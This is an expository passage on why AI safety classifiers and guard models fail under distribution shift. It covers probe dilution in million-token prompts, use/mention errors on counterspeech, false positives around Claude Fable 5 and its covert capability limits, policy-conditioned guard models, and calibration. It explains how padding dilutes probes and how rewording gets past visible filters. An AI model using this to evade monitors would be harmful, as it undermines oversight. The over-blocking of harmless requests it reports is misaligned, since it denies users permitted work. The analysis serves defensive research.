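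Kramár and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with harmful requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories.

The simplest probe, a mean-pooled linear probe, scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

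A small calculation shows why averaging fails. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 4, and every harmless token in the prompt scores −1. A probe flags the prompt if the average score is above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe uses a weighted average, in which each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Total tokens in the prompt | Plain average | Attention-weighted average | Highest token score |
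|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the request alone) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 900,000 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 4.0 |

A classifier that takes a plain average over tokens misses the harmful request once harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones by more than four to one. With attention weights, it takes more harmless tokens to cause this failure, but it still happens. In the longest prompt, the 100 harmful tokens together receive less than 2% of the total weight.

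Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored above 0 by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance.

### Probes that look for the worst passage

Kramár and colleagues designed probes to deal with both problems while still training them only on short prompts. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each.

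A second design, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This makes it less sensitive to a single odd token. In the example above, if one harmless token scored 5 and its nine neighbours each scored −1, their average with equal attention weights would be −0.4, and the probe would not flag the prompt.

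A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and independently produced one similar to MultiMax.

The table compares these probes with the older ones and with Gemini models that read the prompt and judge it directly.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
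|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
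| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The rolling attention probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on both short and long prompts. MultiMax found nearly all the long attacks, but the version with 20 heads also flagged most of the harmless long prompts, roughly as expected from the calculation. Length is also a problem for some language models. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

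Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. A better design worked nearly as well without this expense.

The new designs did not handle every change of format well. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probes' training data included only 41 such attacks.

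### Length shift without dilution

Length can also cause failures without dilution. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless reference prompts. The detector uses only the activations at the last token, so it does not average over the text. With short reference prompts, its AUC for harmful content was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554, barely better than guessing, on prompts of over 1,000 tokens.

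A separate text-embedding model could detect the harmful content about equally well from the beginning, middle or end of these prompts, so the content was not buried. The failure seems to have occurred because last-token activations change as a prompt gets longer, so a long prompt resembles neither group of short references. Using long reference prompts for long inputs raised the AUC to 0.722. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828.

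These prompts had at most about 6,500 tokens, so a detector developed on short messages may already fail on an ordinary document.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies prompts with scores in between.

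The results are weighted errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. When Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than either alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and an appendix to the paper gives the share sent to Flash as about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The weighted error also covers many kinds of prompt, including disguised attacks, so it does not show how much the combination helps with length.

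The arrangement cannot correct a probe that is confidently wrong. In the calculation above, the plain average gives a long prompt with a hidden attack almost the same score as a long prompt without one, and neither would reach Flash.

### Probes trained on synthetic data

McKenzie and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about probes for high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six outside datasets that included medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations involving software tools. The mean AUC was 0.916, which they describe as robust generalisation.

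The AUC had been above 0.99 on synthetic test data, so the drop is about the same size as the one Fomin found with Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.996 to 0.912. The match may be partly coincidence, because the tasks differ and one figure averages separate datasets while the other pools them. The two papers disagree partly about whether an AUC of 0.91 on unfamiliar data counts as a success. At strict thresholds, both probes missed more than half of the cases they were meant to detect.

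Differences in the training data probably helped. GPT-4o wrote high-stakes and low-stakes examples in pairs about the same subject and the same kinds of people, under instructions to keep the two as similar as possible. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The researchers also varied the language, length, tone and style of the examples, and each variation appears in both classes. A classifier therefore could not get the label from the format, as it could with Mosscap.

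McKenzie and colleagues also removed examples dominated by giveaway words, such as "crisis" or "minor". Some word cues must have remained, because they report that a simple word-count classifier was right on 88.9% of the training data. But a classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe must have learned something beyond vocabulary.

The tests were also easier in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets, so the definition of high-stakes stayed the same. The researchers discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as borderline or labelled with low confidence, which removed many of the hardest cases from the tests. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so the labels were at least reasonable.

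The text changed substantially, but less than in the Gemini study, because the inputs were far shorter than a million tokens. The outside datasets differed clearly from the training data in vocabulary, and their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic examples.

No experiment separates the effect of the paired examples from that of the consistent labels. The probe's results also varied across datasets, which the average does not show. Only two of the six datasets were not used in development. On one of these, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.90 and beat nearly all the language models in the comparison. On the other, the mental-health posts, it did worse than almost all of them, partly because it flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?"

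Adding 32 labelled examples from the new source clearly improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues had prompted for the same task. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

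## Failures when the intent or the rule differs but the words do not

On a live service, the correct label for the same words can change, either because someone else sends them for a different purpose or because the operator changes its policy.

### Three hard pairs

Intent is the writer's purpose in sending a message. A common mistake about intent is to confuse using a phrase with mentioning it. A person who insults a stranger with a slur uses the slur, while a person who repeats it to complain about the insult mentions it. The rest of the complaint usually makes the purpose clear.

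Other pairs differ in whether the writer wants protection or wants to do harm. A shopkeeper or a thief could ask "How do shoplifters get past security tags?", and the wording doesn't show which of them wrote it. Adding "I own a shop" wouldn't settle this, because a thief could write that too.

A nurse and a person in crisis might both ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A mistake is much more serious here, and blocking the message isn't good for either of them, because the nurse needs the answer and the person in crisis needs help.

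### Why text alone is sometimes not enough

These pairs suggest a short argument:

1. The correct label depends on the writer's intent.
2. People with different intents can send identical text.
3. So a classifier that receives only the text cannot be right about all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people send the painkiller question in the same words, and 30 of them are in crisis. The classifier gives every copy the same score, so any threshold either flags all 1,000, with 970 false alarms, or misses all 30 people in crisis. Flagging copies at random would, on average, flag the same share of people in crisis as of everyone else.

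If a share p of the people who send a text have a harmful purpose or need help, the lowest possible error rate on that text is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 3% here. This is called irreducible error, because a larger model or more training data can't lower it. The operator can only choose which error to make. If it considers a miss more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag everyone who sends the text.

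Many policies restrict content whatever the writer's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. When somebody asks Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, about virology, toxicology or molecular design, a classifier sends the request to a weaker model. The rule covers vaccine researchers as well as people who want a weapon, so the classifier can be right about both without knowing who is asking. Anthropic is therefore withholding the stronger model's answers from the researchers on purpose. It acknowledges this drawback, pointing out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

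The second premise is true of single messages, but less often of whole conversations. A user who has spent ten messages discussing stock losses and staff rotas is probably a shopkeeper. Earlier messages help less when users lie, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Checking who the user is can help when the conversation isn't enough. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards.

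The conclusion also assumes that the system must either pass or block each message, when a triage system can refer difficult ones to a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the message has the same problem as the classifier. Referral helps if the reviewer can read the account's history, ask a question, or write a reply that is safe for everyone who might have sent the message. A reply to the painkiller question could say that an overdose is an emergency and explain where to get help.

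The argument is sound, but it covers only cases where the policy depends on purpose and the classifier's entire input is the same whatever the purpose. Many real mistakes about intent are reducible, meaning that the input contained the information needed but the classifier did not use it.

### Counterspeech that classifiers mistake for hate

Counterspeech, in which people answer hateful or false claims, shows how much of the error can be reducible. A reply often has to repeat the claim it rejects. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on pairs of harmful statements and replies. In one pair, the statement says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest shared stretch of text averaged 3.4 words.

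The table shows the share of each kind of text that the classifiers flagged as hateful. The margins of error are up to about 10 percentage points.

| Classifier | Hate speech flagged | Counterspeech flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 63% | 20% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 67% | 21% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech detector | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 11% |
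| GPT-4 | 80% | 9% |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged the replies about as often as the hate, so on these pairs it was no better than guessing. A RoBERTa model for detecting fake news did no better on misinformation, flagging 95% of the false claims and 98% of the replies that corrected them.

Topic words explain some of the errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but none of those defending disabled people. Replies that corrected vaccine myths were more likely to be flagged if they contained words such as "mRNA" and "gene", and less likely if they openly called the claim a lie. Errors were also more common in replies with quotation marks, even though these can signal mention. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies correcting misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not. Gligorić and colleagues expected this, because people tend to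 quote the most severe language word for word.

Adding a definition of use and mention, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step to GPT-4's prompt cut the share of counterspeech it flagged as hateful from 8.9% to 1.6%, while recall on real hate fell only from 80% to 78%. The texts were the same, so most of the original false alarms were reducible. Writing out the reasoning is too slow for a first-pass filter, but the examples alone lowered the rate to 5.0%.

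GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The remedy also has a weakness that newer models may share. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a filter that is lenient towards counterspeech might also pass harmful text written to look like counterspeech.

### XSTest

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) tests for a similar reducible error in how chatbots handle requests. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. A careful reader can tell the two kinds apart from the words alone, so a perfect score would show that a model interprets requests correctly, but not that it can distinguish a shopkeeper from a thief who sends the same request.

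*Shieldstral* reports a recent guard model's "XSTest" score on a 449-example version that tests how well models classify chatbots' responses. A model could do well on that version and still raise false alarms on the original prompts.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it put safety classifiers around the model. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user was told and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable still answered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but its help was deliberately weakened and the user was not told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

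Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, had reason to worry about this rule, because training a model to test a safety method may require the same code as building a competitor to Claude. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay by a researcher in the field, reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the limits. The essay describes a fear and does not count any cases, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done because the limits were hidden.

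The first-hand reports of flagged work concern the visible safeguards. In the comments on the essay, one user describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. In *Anthropic Was Right About One Thing*, Sakai, who runs a medical software company, reports the same switch during a discussion of AI honesty and safety classifier design. Sakai blames words such as "distillation" and "weaponization", but this is a guess because Anthropic's system doesn't show what triggered the switch. The next day, a medical exam question about a kidney infection set off repeated downgrades.

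Sakai argues that such errors are unavoidable because the text of a prompt does not contain its author's intent. That is true of the shoplifting question but not of this case, which Sakai says a person reading the full conversation would have recognised as harmless at once, so the error was reducible.

Anthropic apologised within two days for hiding the limits, but not for flagging alignment research. It said that flagged requests about frontier AI development would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because that allowed them to be narrower. When users can see what a classifier flags, attackers can keep rewording a request until it passes, so the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests. Anthropic warned that this would produce more false positives. Alignment researchers may therefore have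 been flagged more often after the change, but they could now see when it happened and complain.

### False alarms that Anthropic chose to accept

Many of Fable's other false alarms had little to do with ambiguous intent. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous and undated test, asked the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or economic statistics. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance.

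Anthropic chose to block some harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block anyway, to make misses and successful jailbreaks less likely. At launch, the company also blocked almost every biology query. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the model's safety documentation, defends the choice. It puts the share of ordinary queries affected at around 5% and argues that the realistic alternative was no public access to Fable at all.

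By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules to spell out more harmless uses that it should allow, and had retrained it on new data based on those rules. Biology-related downgrades fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The retrained classifier had no new information about who was asking, so an inability to distinguish intent cannot have caused most of the earlier downgrades. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so some of the drop may have come from missing more of those requests.

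### Guard models that ignore the written policy

Anthropic needed new data and a retrained classifier to change its rules. Some guard models are meant to avoid this by taking the policy as part of their input, so that an operator can edit the policy text and have the model apply the new version immediately. This turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, because the changed rule is now part of the input x.

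The model still has to learn to read the policy, and ordinary training does little to teach this. Suppose every training example comes with the same policy, which bans threats and sexual content. A model that reads the policy and a model that has memorised "flag threats and sexual content" will give the same answers and have the same loss. The difference appears only when the policy changes. If an operator removes sexual content from the list, only the model that reads the policy will stop flagging it.

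Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies they were trained on, even though both receive policy definitions in their prompts during training and developers can change those definitions later. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that guard models trained on a fixed set of policies are too cautious when given new ones.

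### Training on altered policies

Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training as a remedy, which alters the policies in various ways during training so that the model can't rely on memorising them. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well as or better than existing eight-billion-parameter guard models on policies it had not seen. A larger model trained the same way might do better still.

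*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes one method for altering a policy. The method starts with a text and the list of policy categories that the text violates. The training program randomly removes some categories from the policy and may add a new one that the text violates, one that it doesn't, or both. The label is "unsafe" if the text violates any category in the altered policy, and "safe" otherwise.

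Take a message that contains a threat and nothing else forbidden. The table shows how its label follows from the policy.

| Policy during training | Label |
|---|---|
| Threats, sexual content | Unsafe |
| Sexual content | Safe |
| Sexual content, spam | Safe |
| Sexual content, messages that mention a weapon (the threat mentions a knife) | Unsafe |

The program can work out each label, so nobody has to annotate the message again. A model that always flags threats would now be wrong on the second and third rows.

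*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the strictest form of this idea to images. Each of its 1,908 training groups pairs one image with a policy that should block it and a policy that should allow it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets exactly half of the examples right. *AdaGuard* (2026), which covers the behaviour of AI agents, makes finer changes. Some examples keep the agent's actions fixed and change an exception or a numerical limit in the policy. Others keep the policy fixed and change a fact, such as whether the user had authorised the action. The second kind is also useful for judging intent, because it trains the model to use the detail that determines whether the same action is acceptable.

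### Shieldstral's yes/no questions

*Shieldstral* replaces a long policy with a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The training data pair the same text with several questions. In one example, somebody encourages a plan to set a building on fire while people are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a related category that doesn't apply. A model that only detects harmful text in general would answer "yes" to both.

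About 45 million of the training examples come from public text datasets. A language model produced another 4.4 million by rewriting harmless texts to violate one category but not a similar one. The wording of the questions and instructions also varies, so that the trained model doesn't depend on one phrasing.

The developers tested Shieldstral on a separate list of 52 narrow categories. Each question came with texts that matched it and texts that were harmful in a related way but did not match. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS Safeguard, which has nearly seven times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before answering.

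An earlier test on a validation set shows what each stage of training contributed. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 46% | about 10% | 61% |
| Public and generated data | 95% | about 50% | 84% |
| Merged model | 86% | about 13% | 89% |

The correct answer is "yes" for about 62% of the examples in this set. A model that always output "yes" would therefore have an F1 of 77%, so the rise from 61% to 84% is less impressive than it looks. After training on the generated data, the model still output "yes" for about half of the texts that didn't match the question. The final version combines the parameters of both models with a small contribution from a general-purpose one, which removed most of those false alarms.

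Ten of the 12 broad groups that the new categories belong to have a rough counterpart in the training data, although none of the new categories exactly matches a training category. The results show that Shieldstral can redraw the boundaries between familiar harms, which is easier than applying a rule about something absent from its training data.

Results differ on how well such training transfers. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised the score on that benchmark's test from 64.8 to 70.3, but raised scores on two other benchmarks only slightly. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports better transfer for a guard model that judges whether a web agent, an AI system that operates websites, has followed a written policy. Accuracy was about 93% on the kinds of website included in training and 90.8% on kinds left out.

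The two results may differ because the tests changed different things. Leaving out one kind of website changes the subject, but the remaining examples still come from the same collection and have the same format. Moving to another benchmark can also change the format and the labelling, and this kind of change also hurt Fomin's probes.

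## Why a confident score is not evidence of competence

After any of the shifts described so far, a classifier still returns a score, and a score of 0.99 on unfamiliar text looks the same as a score of 0.99 on familiar text. Operators often treat that number as the answer to three different questions:

- Which label is more likely, going by the features the classifier has learned?
- How often is the classifier right when it gives this score?
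- Is this message of a kind that the classifier was trained on?

A confidence score measures only how strongly the classifier favors one label over the others. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, measures how often the classifier is right at a given score, but only for the source of messages on which it was tested. Neither measures how closely a message resembles the training data, although some out-of-distribution detectors use low confidence as a rough sign of unfamiliar text.

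Suppose a filter trained on delivery chat gives a score of 0.02 to a teenager's message about hiding "barcodes", meaning scars from self-harm. The score is low because similar words appeared mostly in harmless delivery messages. A calibration test might confirm that 2% of delivery messages with this score are harmful, but the rate may be different for messages from teenagers in distress. Neither number indicates that the training data contained no messages like this one.

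### How a few cues produce near-certainty

If the log-odds of harm in a logistic regression start at 0 and each learned cue adds 2, one cue gives a probability of 0.88, two give 0.98 and three give 0.998. A programmer who asks how to defend a chatbot against prompt injection could easily use three such words. The rest of the question lowers the score only if it contains words the classifier has learned to associate with harmless messages. Words that never appeared in training have no weight, so they don't change the score.

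A message without any known cues can also get a confident score. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, as they might if most of the training messages were harmless. A message with no words the classifier recognises then scores 0.018, which means 98% confidence that it is harmless.

Guard models have a similar limitation because their score depends only on the difference between the raw values for the two answers. Values of 10 and 6 give the same 0.98 as values of 1 and −3. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave guard models a single space as the user's message in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, and Llama Guard 2 put it at 98.9%. The label is right because a blank message is harmless, but both models were confident with no content to classify.

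### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that one common family of neural networks gives high-confidence predictions on sufficiently remote inputs. These networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

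As a number α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in a single region. The gaps between the raw outputs for different classes then grow in proportion to α, and the softmax, which converts these outputs into probabilities, gives one class a probability that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every input x, if no two classes have identical weights in any region. Dividing the outputs by a constant doesn't prevent this, because the gaps still grow without limit.

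The theorem also requires inputs that can be arbitrarily large, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Nor does it apply directly to modern text encoders, because their vocabulary is fixed and their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The theorem can't explain every confident mistake about an unusual message.

The effect is easy to reproduce in a logistic regression on raw word counts. If the log-odds start at 0 and a message's words add 1, the message scores 0.73. The same message pasted five times in a row scores 0.993, although the repetition adds no evidence. Not every kind of model has to be highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities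 when the input is far from every stored example.

### Measuring calibration

Confidence here means the probability the classifier assigns to the label it outputs. A message with a harmfulness score of 0.02 therefore gets the label "harmless" with a confidence of 0.98. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the labels it outputs at that level are correct.

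The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the test messages into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (messages in bin / all messages) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an example with 1,000 messages.

| Average confidence | Messages | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
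|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 720 | 90% | 8 points |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.9%. This classifier is overconfident because its average confidence is 93.4% but its accuracy is 85.5%.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a model that scores every message 0.001 has an ECE of zero and misses every harmful message. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a less extreme case among general-purpose language models used as moderators. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything with high confidence, so its ECE was only 3% on harmful items but 73% on harmless ones.

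Two other measures compare each score with the correct label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label, and negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss that developers use in training. A harmful message with a score of 0.4 adds 0.36 to the Brier total and 0.92 to the negative log-likelihood total. With a score of 0.01, it adds 0.98 and 4.6, so negative log-likelihood is especially sensitive to confident mistakes.

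### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. They suggested this happens because a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. On one image dataset, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stage of training in which the network's probability estimates got worse.

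Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number T, which the developer chooses to minimise the cross-entropy on a validation set. With two classes and log-odds z, the corrected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.88. It keeps the messages in the same order, so it can't improve recall at a given false-positive rate. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a film-review classifier from 6.6% to 1.8%, and that of a classifier for newsgroup posts from 8.0% to 4.1%. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution.

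The earlier toy classifier, which relied on a threat and a trigger word, shows what can happen without that assumption. Its scores were exactly right on the training source. It was then used on a service where the trigger word was equally common in harmful and harmless messages.

| | Confidence | Correct on the training source | Correct on the new service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the same label | 99% | 99% | 80% |
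| The cues conflict | 83% | 83% | 20% |

Each row covers half of the messages on the new service, so the ECE rises from 0 to 41%. A temperature fitted on the training source would be exactly 1, so it would change nothing. Even a temperature fitted on the new service couldn't correct the second row, because no temperature can lower confidence below 50%.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling on images distorted in 80 ways, varying in kind and strength. The ECE stayed low when the distortion was slight but rose considerably as the distortion increased. They also simulated a shift in ad-click data by randomly replacing some of the categories that described each ad. On the shifted data, the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

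In one study, a classifier trained on posts from ten newsgroups was given posts from ten others, for which none of its labels was right. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase its uncertainty about these posts. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better in most of the study's experiments, but calibration got worse as the shift increased under every method tested. These networks are much older than today's guard models, so the exact error rates matter less than the pattern.

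### Calibration of guard models

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of guard models on several benchmarks. It also introduces a guard model for finance, medicine and law, and a test set with many technical terms, ExpGuardTest. One harmful request is for ways to hide "haircuts", which in finance are deductions from the value of an asset to allow for risk. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for classifying prompts.

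| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | ExpGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 46.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama Guard | 3.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 21.0% | 43.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 19.7% |
| WildGuard | 5.6% | 17.4% | 2.2% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| ExpGuard | 4.5% | 11.4% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

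ShieldGemma's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 15 times as high on HarmBench as on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. A developer who tested it only on the latter two would have concluded that its confidence was trustworthy.

The HarmBench column should be read with some caution because all of its prompts are harmful. If a classifier is well calibrated, 30% of the messages it gives a score of 0.3 are harmful. A benchmark of only harmful messages would include that 30% and leave out the rest, so the classifier would be 70% confident that each one was harmless and wrong every time. ShieldGemma missed 57% of the HarmBench prompts, while Llama Guard 3 missed 2%, which explains much of the difference between their ECE figures. But ExpGuardTest also contains harmless prompts, and ShieldGemma's ECE there was still 43.3%.

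When ExpGuard classified chatbots' responses, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.8% on ExpGuardTest and 25.0% on SafeRLHF, an outside collection. The first figure is low partly because the same process produced ExpGuardTest and much of ExpGuard's training data.

Liu and colleagues had already found similar variation when they tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on HarmBench. Choi and colleagues reported lower figures for the same model, so neither set should be treated as exact, but both show a much higher ECE on HarmBench. On one test set that Liu and colleagues examined closely, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

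Liu and colleagues also tested whether a temperature fitted on XSTest would work on other benchmarks. On XSTest itself, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all six models that could classify prompts, and Llama Guard's fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. On the other six prompt collections, the average ECE, calculated from the published figures, changed by less than one percentage point for every model and rose for three of them. The averages in the paper look better partly because they include XSTest.

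The same method helped more with responses, lowering the average ECE for eight of nine models. The exception was MD-Judge, initially the best calibrated, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Hu obtained much larger gains by fitting the temperature on half of a pool of items from seven benchmarks and testing it on the other half. The ECE of the six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The comparison isn't exact because Liu and colleagues studied different models, but we would expect this contrast if temperature scaling works mainly on familiar sources.

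Liu and colleagues tried another correction that needs no labelled data. It adjusts the model's confidence by dividing each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for a blank message. This reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. An operator without labels from the new source couldn't have known whether the correction would reduce the error or increase it.

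Newer training methods can improve calibration without solving the problem. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases also improved their calibration. Lek and colleagues found an average expected calibration error of 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard on benchmarks held out from LLaDA-Guard's training. Despite its higher calibration error, Qwen3Guard was the best of the models they compared at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

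### Whether confidence still ranks errors

An operator may not need accurate probabilities. If mistakes tend to have lower confidence scores than correct decisions, people can check the lowest-scoring decisions first, even if only 70% of the decisions scored at 90% are correct.

Setting aside the least confident items often lowers the error rate on the rest, even when the model is poorly calibrated. In the toy example, the ECE on the new service is 41%, but the less confident half of the messages contains 80% of the errors. Hu found that setting aside the least confident items lowered the error rate on the remainder for every model. The benefit was smallest for OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE in the main ranking. Averaged over all possible shares of items to set aside, its error rate on the remainder was 24.6%, compared with about 32% if the items had been chosen at random. For Gemma-2-9B,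 the figures were 8.2% and about 17%.

A classifier can also rank harmful prompts above harmless ones well but still miss many of them because its threshold is badly placed. At its default threshold, ShieldGemma caught 10.4% of the harmful prompts in ExpGuardTest. With thresholds reset to allow a 5% false-positive rate in each field, it would have caught 54.8%. But to reset the thresholds, an operator has to realise that the source of the prompts has changed and then obtain harmless examples from the new source.

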